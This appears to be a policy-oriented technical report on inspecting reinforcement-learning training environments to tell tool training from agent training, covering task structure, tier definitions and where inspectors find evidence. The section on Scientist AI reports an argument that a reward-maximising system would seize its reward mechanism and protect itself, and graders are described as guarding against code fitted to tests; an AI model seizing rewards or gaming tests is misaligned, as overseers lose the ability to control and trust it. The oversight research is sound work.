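# Inspecting reinforcement-learning environments and sandboxes for evidence of agent training

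## Training environments and the reason to inspect them

In reinforcement learning, a program attempts a task, a scoring rule grades the attempt, and a training algorithm changes the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, first train them to predict text and then use reinforcement learning to improve them at particular kinds of work. For much of that work, the model needs something to act on, such as a codebase to edit, a database to change or web pages to search. A training environment is the software that provides this, along with the tasks and the scoring.

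The main reason to inspect environments is that a competent programmer can read them, while nobody can read a trained model's weights in the same way. An environment is ordinary software, with source files, settings, version numbers and test scripts. The weights are a very large set of numbers, and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) says we understand them little better than we could read thoughts by looking into a brain. If a government wanted to permit AI tools and forbid general autonomous agents, its inspectors could not find the difference in the weights, but they might find some of it in the software where the developer trained the model.

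### One coding task, from instruction to weight update

To train a model to fix bugs, a developer might create a task consisting of a small calendar program that wrongly rejects 29 February, a written instruction to repair it, and some tests that try out dates. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an open account of how Amazon researchers trained a mid-sized model, describes thousands of coding tasks, each stored as a directory containing an instruction file, a recipe for building the sandbox in which the model will work, and a test script.

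That computer is the *sandbox*, an isolated machine that is usually a container or virtual machine. It starts from a stored bundle of files called the *container image*. A program called the *harness* sends the model the instruction and a description of the available tools. Amazon's coding setup had a single tool, which ran any shell command and returned the output, error messages and exit code. In each *turn*, the model writes a command, such as one that lists the files, and the harness runs it in the sandbox and returns the result. In later turns, the model reads the calendar code, edits it, runs it, and may break and repair it. Attempts in Amazon's coding stage took tens or hundreds of commands.

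When the model stops, the *grader* runs. In Amazon's version, the environment copies the tests into the sandbox, runs them on the state the model left, and returns 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. Copying the tests in only after the model stops keeps it from writing code to fit them. *CodeMidas* (2026), which describes a method for turning existing codebases into training tasks, includes the same precaution. An *episode* is one attempt, from fresh sandbox to score, and a *rollout* is the record of its text, commands and results. In training, the score is called the *reward*. The tasks, harness and grader together make up the *environment*.

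The reward then has to change the model. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, report one run in enough detail to follow the arithmetic. Their model attempted each task eight times, and the algorithm rated every attempt against the other attempts at the same task:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, and $\hat{A}_i$, its *advantage*, measures how much better or worse the attempt did than its group. If two of eight attempts at the calendar bug pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of roughly +1.7 and each failing one roughly −0.6. (The graders in this run gave partial credit, but pass-or-fail keeps the example simple.) The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the text and commands of the passing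 attempts slightly more probable and those of the failing attempts slightly less probable. The calculation includes only what the model wrote, not the output of the tools. If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task in that round.

This process then repeats. Each round of the run used 16 tasks, produced 128 rollouts, and made two weight updates. After 108 rounds, the run had gone through 1,700 tasks about once, with some 13,800 rollouts and 216 updates.

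Researchers call a model in this position a *policy*, meaning a rule that turns what the model has seen so far into probabilities for what it does next. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a survey, contrasts two ways of training a policy. In the older way, an episode is a single prompt and a single answer. In the newer way, the model acts over many steps, sees only part of the situation at each step, and affects what it will see later through its actions. Both can involve code and tests. For example, the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on single-turn coding tasks, where unit tests score one piece of code and the episode ends. So the presence of tests in a grader does not show that an environment is for agent training. The next section covers the features that do.

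### Proposals to permit tools and forbid agents

The case for inspecting environments rests on proposals to keep AI systems as tools. Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, sees the most danger in systems that combine high autonomy (acting with little outside direction), high generality (working across many domains) and high intelligence (being good at cognitive tasks). A system that lacks one of the three is easier to manage. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a question-answering system can be general and very capable but passive. Aguirre wants governments to stop the development of systems that have all three properties at or above the level of human experts. He proposes hard caps on the computation used to train and run models, together with strict liability for harm from systems that combine the three. Developers could escape strict liability by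 showing that their system is weak, narrow or passive.

An auditor can measure computation but has no comparable way to measure passivity. Aguirre acknowledges part of this difficulty in a footnote, where he says it may be hard to build an extremely general and capable system that people cannot easily make autonomous. He also does not forbid all agents, since his table of AI types classifies "competent but narrow and controllable agents" as tools.

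In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, a system designed to have no agency, which would explain the world without acting in it. One component generates theories to account for data, and another answers questions with probabilities. They argue that a reinforcement-learning system that maximises reward has reason to do whatever raises its score, and that if it can seize control of the reward mechanism, its optimal strategy is to do so and protect itself. They would therefore fix Scientist AI's training objective independently of interactions with the real world. They foresee three uses for the system: as a tool for human scientists, as a guardrail that estimates the harm in an agent's proposed action and can block it, and as a help in building more powerful AI safely.

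That paper presents Scientist AI as a research plan. A laboratory that followed the plan strictly should have little need for environments in which its own model earns reward by acting. It might well keep some anyway, because a guardrail has to be tested on agents, so finding such software on its servers would not prove that it had departed from the plan.

The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that restraint of this kind is unstable, for two reasons. The first is economic. Users want a task done rather than advice on how to do it, and a human who approves each step becomes the bottleneck. If the human accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, improving the algorithm can at most double the system's speed. The second reason is that a system that can choose which data to look at, which experiment to run or how long to compute will usually learn and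 infer better than one that cannot, and an agent can always just give an answer instead of acting. Gwern allows that law and fear of disaster may slow the shift, but expects the pressure to persist.

The second half looks stronger now that developers train question-answering systems by having them act. Chang and colleagues trained their model to answer hard factual questions in an environment with web search, page retrieval and a Python interpreter, allowing up to 100 tool calls per question. The grader gave no positive reward to any attempt with fewer than two successful tool calls. The user of such a system gets an answer, as from any tool, even though the system was trained to act over many turns. This suggests that developers under a tool-only rule would have steady reasons to drift from building tools into building agents, and that their word alone would be poor evidence of compliance,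 though it doesn't show that the rule must fail.

The line between a tool and an agent can be thin. In an early statement of the tool idea, which Gwern quotes at length, Holden Karnofsky explains that both can share the same first step of working out which action would score best. The tool then displays the result, while the agent executes it. Karnofsky offered this as reassurance, since programmers can choose the second step. An inspector should find it less reassuring, because the second step may be a few lines that somebody adds to the harness after training.

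In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Hugging Face place systems on a five-level scale. At the lowest level, the model's output has no influence on what the surrounding program does. At the second, the model picks between branches of the program. At the third, it chooses tools and their inputs, and at the fourth, it decides whether to continue and with which step. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. Mitchell and colleagues oppose only this last level, which they describe as writing and executing code "beyond predefined constraints".

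On this scale, the model in the calendar task belongs on the fourth or fifth level because it controls when to continue and writes and runs code. The exact level depends on whether a sandbox counts as a predefined constraint. Aguirre's table lists advanced coding assistants as an example of Tool AI, so the same product could be permitted under his proposal even though it is close to the forbidden extreme of the scale.

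These proposals do not settle how an outsider would tell a tool from an agent. A tool-only rule, wise or not, would be weak if nobody could check compliance, and training environments are one of the few places where a check could start.

### Existence, use and effect

An inspector who finds a task directory like the one for the calendar bug might try to use it to prove that the environment existed, that a developer trained a model in it, and that the training made the model an agent. The evidence for each claim is harder to obtain and interpret than the evidence for the one before it.

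A copy of an environment's files is enough to show that the environment exists, but it is little help in determining the environment's purpose. Chang and colleagues kept their terminal tasks in the format of Harbor, a framework also used for Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark of command-line work, so directories with much the same structure are used for both training and testing. Having the files also doesn't show that a developer trained on them. The Amazon group trained on about 4,000 coding tasks and left out about 10,000 others it had available.

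To prove that an environment was used for training, an inspector has to look outside it. *Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers* (2026) lists what the optimizer, the part of the system that changes the weights, needs from a rollout: the sequence of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), a mask showing which tokens the model produced, the probabilities the model gave them at the time, and the reward. The environment can run identically whether this data is used to update the weights or only to report results. The training configuration and logs would show which happened, but an outsider can seldom see them. Aguirre mentions hardware that could one day give cryptographic proof of which code and data went into a model, which would supply the missing evidence.

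Training sometimes gives a model habits that are visible in its later behaviour. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, describes a model that had learned in training to look for its files in a directory named /workspace and kept doing so when an evaluation put them elsewhere. On tasks that did not state the working directory, it needed twice as many commands and its pass rate fell by 40%. This is evidence that the model had practised in sandboxes with that layout, but it does not identify which ones, since many unrelated environments could share a directory name.

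To show that an environment affected a model, an inspector needs to compare the same model before and after training in it, on tasks from outside the training set. Even that comparison can give an unclear answer. Before Amazon's model entered any reinforcement-learning environment, its developers had trained it to imitate about 549,000 samples of coding-agent work and 3.6 million samples in a category for general agents. The coding environment then raised its score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bugs from real software projects, from 65.6% to 67.8%. After two more stages of training, the finished model scored 65.6% again. Chang and colleagues note that the coding stage was short and limited by available computing power. Still, an inspector who proved that this environment was used would have found real agent training but no lasting gain on the benchmark it was meant to improve.

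Mehta and colleagues got much larger gains. Their model's score rose from 67.4% to 82.0% on one version of Terminal-Bench, and from 1 to 5 of 20 tasks on a benchmark of software projects that take hours. These results call for some caution because the researchers work for Surge AI, the company that built the training tasks, and they ran each benchmark only once. If the results hold, training improved a model that could already work as a coding agent, rather than turning a tool into an agent.

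They also cite earlier work from their group that makes it harder to sort environments by appearance. Training on office work, with no software tasks, raised a model's score on a software benchmark from 20.5% to 26.3%. Training on single-turn instructions produced its largest gains in multi-turn conversations. If these results hold generally, an environment that no inspector would call agentic can still make a model a better agent, and a list restricted to agentic environments would omit it. Inspecting environments would also miss some agents because, as Aguirre notes, a wrapper can turn a language model into an agent without further training, which leaves no environment to find.

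An inspector therefore starts with what is easiest to prove, first finding the artifacts and then deciding which of them belong to agent training. Next, the developer declares its environments in an inventory, and the inspector checks the inventory against evidence of what the developer holds and runs.

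## Which features make an environment agentic

Zhang and colleagues put their contrast between training a model to answer and training it to act into mathematical form. They write both as versions of a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a problem in which each choice leads to a new situation and further choices. In the answering version, the prompt is $s_0$, the answer is $a$, and the *horizon* $T$, the number of decisions in an episode, is 1. The grader gives the answer a score $r(a)$, and training tries to raise the average score:

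$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}[r(a)]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\pi_\theta$ for the policy those weights produce, and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over the answers that policy would give.

In the acting version, $T$ is greater than 1. The state $s_t$ is everything that is true of the environment at step $t$, which in the calendar task means every file and running program in the sandbox. The model sees only an observation, $o_t = O(s_t)$, such as the output of its last command, so the full name for this version is a *partially observable* Markov decision process. The model then chooses an action $a_t$. This can be plain text, which Zhang and colleagues treat as leaving the environment unchanged, or a structured action such as a tool call, which fetches information or changes something. The transition function $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ gives the probability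 of each possible next state. The reward $R(s_t, a_t)$ can arrive when the task is complete or for partial progress, and is zero at other steps. Training now tries to raise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} R_{T-1}\right]$$

where $R_t$ is short for $R(s_t, a_t)$, the average runs over whole episodes $\tau$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, a reward of 1 at the hundredth step counts as about 0.37.

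Real environments have some of this definition's features without the others, so an inspector could not use it as a checklist. The calendar task clearly trains a model to act, but it gives no reward for partial progress, and there is little uncertainty about the next state because a command run twice on the same files nearly always has the same result.

*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines agentic environments as dynamic, interactive systems designed to train and test language-model agents. That definition is of limited help to an inspector who doesn't yet know what a system is for, but the survey also sorts environments by eight contrasts, two of which are useful here. In a *closed-loop* environment the model receives new observations and adjusts, while in an *open-loop* one it plans everything from the first observation. In an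 *online* environment the model's actions are carried out, while in an *offline* one the grader compares them with a recording. TaskBench asks a model to lay out a series of tool calls without running any of them, and Mind2Web compares a model's next click on a saved web page with the click a person made. An inspector who searched a developer's files for tools and web pages would find both, although neither lets the model see the results of its actions. The other contrasts, such as whether observations contain images and whether actions are discrete or continuous, matter much less for this purpose.

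*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) defines agentic environments so broadly that it excludes almost nothing. Its tables of reinforcement-learning environments include GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, alongside code interpreters, software repair and simulated customer service. It counts as an action anything through which an agent can influence what happens later, including decisions that nobody can observe. It also distinguishes the world a model acts in from the task it has there, and treats the horizon as part of the task. The same sandbox could therefore host a one-turn or a hundred-turn exercise, so an inspector has to classify the sandbox and the task together.

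### Eight features and how to observe them

The easiest feature to find is *several turns*, meaning that the model acts, receives a reply and acts again before the episode ends. Prime Intellect, a company with a public hub for sharing environments, documents a software library in which a single-turn environment is a multi-turn one with the maximum number of turns set to 1. An inspector can read that setting but should also check some rollouts, since a limit of 50 doesn't show that the model ever takes a second turn.

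*Persistent state* means that the changes made by one action are still there when a later action runs. An inspector can test for it within an episode by running a command, taking another action, and then rerunning the first command to see whether the output differs. Prime Intellect's library has one class for tools whose results depend only on their inputs, and another for tools that need their own sandbox or database connection in each rollout. State can also persist across episodes, for instance in a notes file that survives the reset. An inspector can detect this by comparing the files at the start of two successive episodes.

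A tool *reads* if it returns information and leaves stored data unchanged. It *writes* if it alters files or records, or sends a message. Developers often connect tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for programs to list their tools and for models to call them. A post by the Model Context Protocol (2026) project describes labels for tools that only read, can destroy data, or reach external systems. By default, a tool without labels is treated as able to write, destroy data and reach external systems. The labels are only hints from whoever wrote the tool, so an inspector should also compare the stored data before and after a call.

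*Network reach* means the model's actions can affect or query computers outside the sandbox. The sandbox settings should show whether this is possible, and trying to connect from inside would confirm it.

*Hidden information* here means information that the model needs, cannot work out from the prompt, and can discover by acting. A hidden answer alone does not count, because every graded task has one. To check for hidden information, an inspector can ask whether a very able person with only the prompt and unlimited patience could finish the task. If so, the task lacks this feature.

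*Late reward* means the score arrives after several turns, so the training algorithm must spread credit or blame over earlier actions. In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), only the last token of the whole episode receives the reward. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead describes a reward at the end of each turn. An inspector can tell which method a developer uses by checking where the code calls the grader.

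The last feature is *who ends the episode*. In Prime Intellect's basic tool environment, the episode stops when the model replies without calling a tool or reaches the turn limit. The model therefore practises deciding whether its work is finished, which Mitchell and colleagues put at the fourth of their five levels. In other environments, a simulated customer ends the conversation, or the harness stops after a fixed number of turns. The stop conditions are usually a few lines of code.

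### The objection that every token is an action

A weakness of the formal definition is that $T$ depends on what counts as a decision. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes a common way of counting in which the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and each new token is an action. A 2,000-token answer then has a horizon of 2,000, and a school maths problem has $T$ far above 1.

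Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL in Name Only?* that this horizon is an illusion. When a model writes out a solution, each new state is just the old text plus one token the model wrote, so the environment adds nothing. They conclude that the problem is really a *contextual bandit*, in which a learner sees some context, picks one option and receives a reward. Here the option is the whole solution, which the model assembles token by token.

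They support this with a derivation. In GRPO, the algorithm behind the group comparison in the calendar example, every token of an answer receives the same advantage, so the advantage factors out of the sum over tokens. With pass-or-fail rewards, and some simplifying assumptions about how far the policy moves in one update, this leaves a weighted sum. Training on it makes passing answers more probable and failing ones less probable, which is close to ordinary supervised training on the model's own graded answers. Samineni and colleagues found that such supervised training did about as well as GRPO on two sets of arithmetic problems.

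Only this argument's observation about states helps an inspector. In single-answer maths, the state contains only the prompt and the model's own words, but once a command returns output, the state includes that too. The choice of algorithm does not separate the two kinds of training. The derivation relies on giving every token the same share of the credit, but Mehta and colleagues also gave each coding attempt a single advantage, although their tasks plainly involved a sequence of decisions.

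Several groups of engineers trying to improve training have settled on the turn as the dividing point. *SeeUPO* (2026) treats a whole reply as one action, so a single-turn task is a contextual bandit and only a multi-turn task involves a sequence of decisions. *Turn-PPO* (2025) points out that the text grows one token at a time within a reply but by a whole block from outside between replies, which makes it harder to estimate how well an attempt is going. *Let It Flow* (2025) groups tokens into chunks that end with a tool call or the end of the task, because most tokens have no external effect. These groups were not trying to satisfy a regulator, so their agreement is some evidence that the turn is a natural unit.

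Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) make a more philosophical version of the objection in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They argue that nobody can say whether a system is an agent without first choosing a frame of reference. The frame fixes where the system ends, what counts as the source of an action, which goals are meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. For example, one could draw the system's boundary around a whole neural network and its random-number generator, or around the last few layers alone. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency a property of someone's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system.

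A regulator can leave this dispute unsettled by defining the boundary between the model and its environment in the rule. For example, the regulator could define the model's side as ending with the text the model produces, and treat everything the harness returns as coming from outside. Two inspectors would then count the same number of turns, even if they disagreed about the nature of agency.

A stricter rule would count only turns in which the environment returns something new. This would exclude a harness that replies "continue" forty times, which only stretches one answer over many turns, but "new" is hard to define. If it means anything the model had not already written, the result of a multiplication is new, and using a calculator twice counts as a sequence of decisions. If it means anything that nobody could work out from the text so far, the calculator is excluded, but so are some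 clear cases of agent training. For example, if a developer pasted the whole calendar program and its test data into the prompt, a sufficiently patient reader could work out the result of every later command, so none of the thirty turns of editing and testing would count. The rule also misses actions that matter but return almost nothing, such as issuing refunds through a tool that might reply "OK" every time.

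Developers could also evade a test that counts turns. A model can write one script that runs a hundred commands, and Zhang and colleagues explicitly allow a single action to contain a sequence of smaller ones. Or a developer could split a fifty-turn episode into fifty one-turn episodes ($T = 1$) and keep the files from one episode to the next.

Under a definition that avoids most of these difficulties, an environment is *agentic* if it meets two conditions. The model must take at least two turns in an episode or in a chain of linked episodes. Its actions must also uncover information that it could not have worked out from the prompt, change something that later turns or the grader depend on, or both. Each command inside a script that the model runs should count as a turn.

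### The definition applied to eight cases

The table shows how the eight features apply to typical versions of eight environments, though a developer could build any of them differently. In these versions, the code interpreter loses its files after every call, both search tools accept only queries, and repository repair happens without network access. The simulated customer ends the customer-service conversation, the tutoring session has a fixed length, and the proof assistant accepts one step at a time and stops when the proof is complete.

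| Environment | Several turns | State persists | Reads | Writes | Network | Hidden information | Late reward | Model ends it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-answer maths | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | 0 |
| Maths with a resetting code interpreter | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes | 4 |
| Search over a frozen index | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes | 5 |
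| Search over the live web | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | 6 |
| Repository repair | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | 7 |
| Customer service with a simulated user and a database | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | 6 |
| Tutoring without tools | yes | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | no | 3 |
| Proof assistant | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no | 5 |

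Judging whether a rule misclassifies a case requires some idea of the right answer. Repository repair and customer service surely count as agentic environments, and single-answer maths does not. An interpreter that keeps no state is close to a pocket calculator. A proof assistant involves long sequences of steps, but its domain is so narrow that Aguirre would probably call the result a tool. The two kinds of search should get the same verdict because the model practises much the same skill in both, and that skill includes a good deal of planning when the model can make up to 100 calls per question, the limit Chang and colleagues set. Tutoring is debatable, but it seems to belong because the model has to find out what a student has misunderstood and adapt its explanations over several turns.

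By this standard, counting every multi-turn environment as agentic wrongly includes the interpreter and the proof assistant. A rule based on the presence of tools makes the same mistake and also excludes tutoring. Zhang and colleagues' account of text fits tutoring poorly too, since a tutor's explanation may change what the student says next. A rule based on lasting changes to stored data excludes tutoring and both kinds of search, and it includes the proof assistant. A rule based on whether the model ends the episode excludes customer service and tutoring but includes the interpreter. A rule based on network access does worst, because it includes only live search.

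Hidden information alone gets all eight cases right. But it would fail on the version of the calendar task with the program pasted into the prompt, and a developer could make that change in an afternoon. The two-part definition still includes that version, because the model's edits persist. The price is that it also includes the proof assistant, where each step changes what remains to be proved. It seems better to handle that case with an exemption for narrow domains than to weaken the definition, since no single environment can show how general a model is. For that an inspector would have to look at the range of environments a developer uses. (Many games raise the same problem.)

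### A bright line, a points score or tiers

The totals in the last column show the problems with a points score. Tutoring has 3 points and the interpreter 4, so no threshold can include tutoring and exclude the interpreter. A threshold of 6 separates the two kinds of search. Live search also ties with customer service, although only the customer-service model can alter an account. Different weights might fix these cases, but someone would have to justify them, and developers could still lower their scores easily. For example, moving the decision to stop from the model to the harness would remove a point but change almost nothing about what the model learns.

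A bright line is quicker to apply and easier to enforce. Its drawback is that everything on one side gets the same treatment, so a session with a simulated student and an environment that can send real payments would fall under one rule. Tiers avoid this:

- Tier 0: the model answers once and nothing comes back before the score.
- Tier 1: the model takes several turns, but it neither uncovers hidden information nor leaves lasting changes. The resetting interpreter belongs here.
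- Tier 2: the model uncovers hidden information, as in both kinds of search and in tutoring.
- Tier 3: the model changes things that stay changed during the episode, as in repository repair, customer service and the proof assistant.
- Tier 4: the changes outlast the episode or affect real systems outside the sandbox.

An environment counts as agentic if it is at tier 2 or above. Reading from the network does not raise the tier, because it affects what could go wrong during training more than what the model learns. An inventory should still record it separately. A browser that could submit forms on live websites would move the search environment to tier 4.

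A regulator could use a line to decide which environments developers must declare, and tiers to decide which of those need closer examination or permission. The line could take in every environment with more than one turn, because declaring a harmless interpreter only adds an entry to an inventory, whereas banning it would take away a useful tool.

Existing scales of autonomy don't fit this job well. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator directs all the work, while an observer only watches. The paper separates autonomy from agency, which in practice depends on the tools a system has. A program that can use only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has low agency and high autonomy. The paper also proposes that an outside body certify how autonomously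 an agent behaves.

Most training episodes, including the interpreter exercise, would rank near the top of this scale because nobody supervises the model while it works. Feng and colleagues also regard autonomy as a choice developers make when designing a product, and the same model with the same tools can operate at any of the five levels. A training environment therefore can't show the level at which a product will run, but it can show whether the model practised asking for approval, since the harness would need a simulated person to give or refuse it.

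### Counting actions instead of describing states

In *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, Osogami (2025) proposes regulating the sequence of actions an agent takes without human intervention, and setting aside the state of the environment. Osogami argues that states are hard to observe in the open world, because nobody knows which features would warn of a catastrophe and nobody could monitor them all. Actions are easier to follow, because developers decide which ones a system can take and can exclude any that are dangerous on their own. The remaining danger comes from long combinations of individually harmless actions.

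In the simplest version, regulators would allow sequences of up to $T$ actions once there was enough evidence that all sequences of up to $T-1$ were very low risk. At the limit, the agent would have to stop or consult a person. Developers would submit a description of the permitted actions, the proposed limit and the evidence that shorter sequences are safe. Osogami suggests counting only actions with tangible effects, such as calls to outside software, not individual tokens. This addresses the token objection in the same way as the engineers' choice of turns. If several agents pass work to one another, the count would cover their combined actions, so a developer could not escape the limit by dividing a job among them.

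Osogami's case against relying on states concerns agents in use, and it is weaker for training environments. *ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes software that generates practice environments for digital assistants. The paper notes that an assistant reading emails and calling services faces an effectively infinite number of states, while the programmer deals with the contents of a few small databases. An inspector with the source files can, like the programmer, see exactly what an action changes. The software also records every tool call and its outcome on the server, so an inspector could count the actions in a sequence without relying on the model's account of them.

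Sequence length alone would be a poor way to rank the eight cases. A model can query a frozen index a hundred times without changing anything, while a customer-service model might cancel the wrong order on its third call. Osogami accepts that length is not a direct measure of risk and argues only that longer sequences allow more dangerous outcomes. The developer also decides what counts as one action, and could count a long script as a single step. Still, the tiers don't measure how long a model works alone, so an environment with five turns can have the same tier as one with five hundred. An inventory could list each environment's tier, its maximum number of actions per episode, and the longest sequence in its logs.

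## Finding a developer's environments

An inspector has to find environments before sorting them into tiers, and the parts of a single environment are often scattered. The instruction and tests for the calendar task might be a row in a dataset, its sandbox might be an image in a company's image store, and its harness might be a package that thousands of other tasks share. Sometimes the settings file for a training run is the only file that references all of them.

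NVIDIA has published settings of this kind for Nemotron 3 Super, a language model it released in 2026. NVIDIA's *Multi-Environment RLVR (Stages 1.1–1.3)* includes a launch command that specifies the starting model, separate files of training and validation tasks, and separate container images for the training software and the sandbox. An inspector who found a similar command at another developer could use it to identify the model, files and images to look for next. The command alone proves only that somebody prepared a run, so the inspector would also want the computing cluster's job records, which should show whether the run took place.

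### Six places to look

A *source repository* holds the code for harnesses and graders, usually with a history of every change. It is good evidence that an environment exists, and any run settings in it that name the environment are some evidence of use. Developers also bundle this code into Python packages, which other programs can install by name and version. For example, NVIDIA distributes NeMo Gym, its open collection of environments, through the public Python package index and describes it there as suited to both evaluation and training.

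A *private registry* does the same job for packages a company doesn't share. Its catalogue lists names, versions and upload dates, and its download logs may show which machines fetched a package shortly before a run. An *image store* can provide similar records for container images. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* setup guide shows how to build the software for NeMo Gym environments into a new image and push it to the user's own registry. The image that runs may then exist only in the user's store, even though NVIDIA wrote the environments.

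*Task datasets* can bring an inspector closer to proof of use. Before training Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA removed the tasks that the model already solved consistently and sorted the rest by difficulty, which requires running a model on the tasks first. Pass rates in a dataset are therefore a sign that a model attempted the tasks, though people also measure pass rates for benchmarks. A list showing which tasks were assigned to which kind of training would be better evidence. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a financial research environment for which NVIDIA used the same tools to record example solutions, train by imitation, train by reinforcement learning and evaluate models. NVIDIA assigned each question to the imitation or reinforcement-learning pool according to its difficulty. An inspector who found only the environment couldn't tell which of the four uses applied, but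 the list of assignments would narrow them down.

The other two places to look are vendors' deliveries and invoices, and accounts on public hubs. In both cases, a third party holds some of the records.

| Place | Who controls it | Existence | Use in training | Effect on a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source repositories and packages | The developer or a public host | Yes | Partly, if run settings name the environment | No |
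| Private registries | The developer | Yes, with versions and dates | Partly, from download logs | No |
| Image stores | The developer or a cloud company | Yes | Partly, from download logs | No |
| Task datasets | The developer | Yes, for the tasks | Partly, from pass rates and training pools | No |
| Deliveries and invoices | The vendor and the developer, with a copy each | Yes | Weakly, from the stated purpose | No |
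| Accounts on public hubs | The hub's operator | Yes | Yes, if the hub also ran the training | Partly, from logged scores |

The last column is nearly empty because a normal training run may not produce the model versions an inspector would need to compare. In its technical report *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA describes training the model on all the environments in the main stage at once, because training on one at a time made it much worse at other things. That stage therefore produced no version of the model trained on every environment but one. To isolate the effect of a single environment, somebody would have to repeat the training without it, and an inspector could hardly demand that for every entry in an inventory.

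### The Environments Hub as a package registry

Prime Intellect's Environments Hub is public, so it shows what an inspector might get from a well-kept private registry. Prime Intellect's *Overview* describes the Hub as a Python package registry. Each environment is a module (a self-contained unit of code) with a file that lists its *dependencies*, the other packages it needs. The Hub distributes the module as a *wheel*, the standard archive format for ready-to-install Python packages.

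An inspector can download a wheel, read the code and record the exact version. The dependencies also help, since a package that requires browser-automation software probably involves web pages. But the wheel may not contain everything. Prime Intellect offers sandboxes as a separate service, and a module can fetch its tasks from elsewhere when it starts, so two runs of the same version might use different tasks.

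The Hub has grown quickly, by the company's own count. More than 30 researchers and companies contributed during a week of private testing before it opened, according to Prime Intellect's *Environments Hub* (2025). By February 2026, it had over 1,000 environments from more than 250 creators and over 100,000 downloads, according to the company's *Introducing Lab* (2026), which also announced a service for training models on Prime Intellect's machines.

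This service can connect a public listing to a training run. A customer writes a short settings file that specifies the model, the number of training steps, the number of rollouts per task and the environment's Hub ID. The platform then provides logs, results and rollouts. A third party could confirm that the environment exists and that a customer trained on it, and the scores would at least show whether the model improved on the training tasks. Prime Intellect reports over 3,000 runs during the service's private test. A large laboratory that trains on its own cluster would leave no such records beyond a download of the environment.

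### Vendors and their records

Developers buy many of their environments, and the sellers keep contracts, invoices and copies of what they delivered. Barber and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, gathered views from 18 people at environment startups and AI laboratories. Their interviewees described contracts worth six or seven figures per quarter. Most put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, and in rare cases $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. Barber and Denain also cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

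Company funding provides newer evidence of the market's growth. Dina (2026), in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*, reports on a startup that builds simulated companies with codebases, support tickets, email and Slack threads. The $40 million it raised includes an earlier funding round. Some of its investors work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, so an inspector should not assume that vendors are independent of the laboratories. Invoices and delivery logs from the time of sale would be safer evidence than a vendor's later account.

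These records are most useful for finding environments that a developer left out of its declaration. If a vendor delivered 40 environments and the developer declared 25, the developer has to explain the other 15. Inspectors can also use the records to connect developers to each other, because vendors sell some environments to several laboratories and charge four or five times as much for exclusive rights. An inspector who found a non-exclusive environment at one laboratory would know what to look for at the vendor's other customers.

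Vendors know much less about how customers use the environments. One employee told Barber and Denain that requests for reinforcement learning outnumbered requests for benchmarks by perhaps 10 or 20 to 1, so a purchase is some evidence of training. But a customer may use an environment only to record good solutions for another model to imitate, and a founder said it would be "pretty hard" to say how customers divide their use. Laboratories are also building more environments themselves, partly to keep their training priorities confidential, so vendor records will tend to omit the environments a developer most wants to hide.

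### What NVIDIA has published

NVIDIA has come closer to publishing an inventory than most companies could be expected to without a legal duty. Its technical report for Nemotron 3 Super lists 21 environments and 37 datasets for the main reinforcement-learning stage, covering maths, code, science, safety, following instructions, long documents, puzzles and tool use. The often-repeated figure of 1.2 million rollouts comes from the company's announcement, *Introducing Nemotron 3 Super*. The report gives 4,096 rollouts per weight update, so 1.2 million would amount to about 290 updates if they all came from this stage. An inspector could compare that number with the training logs.

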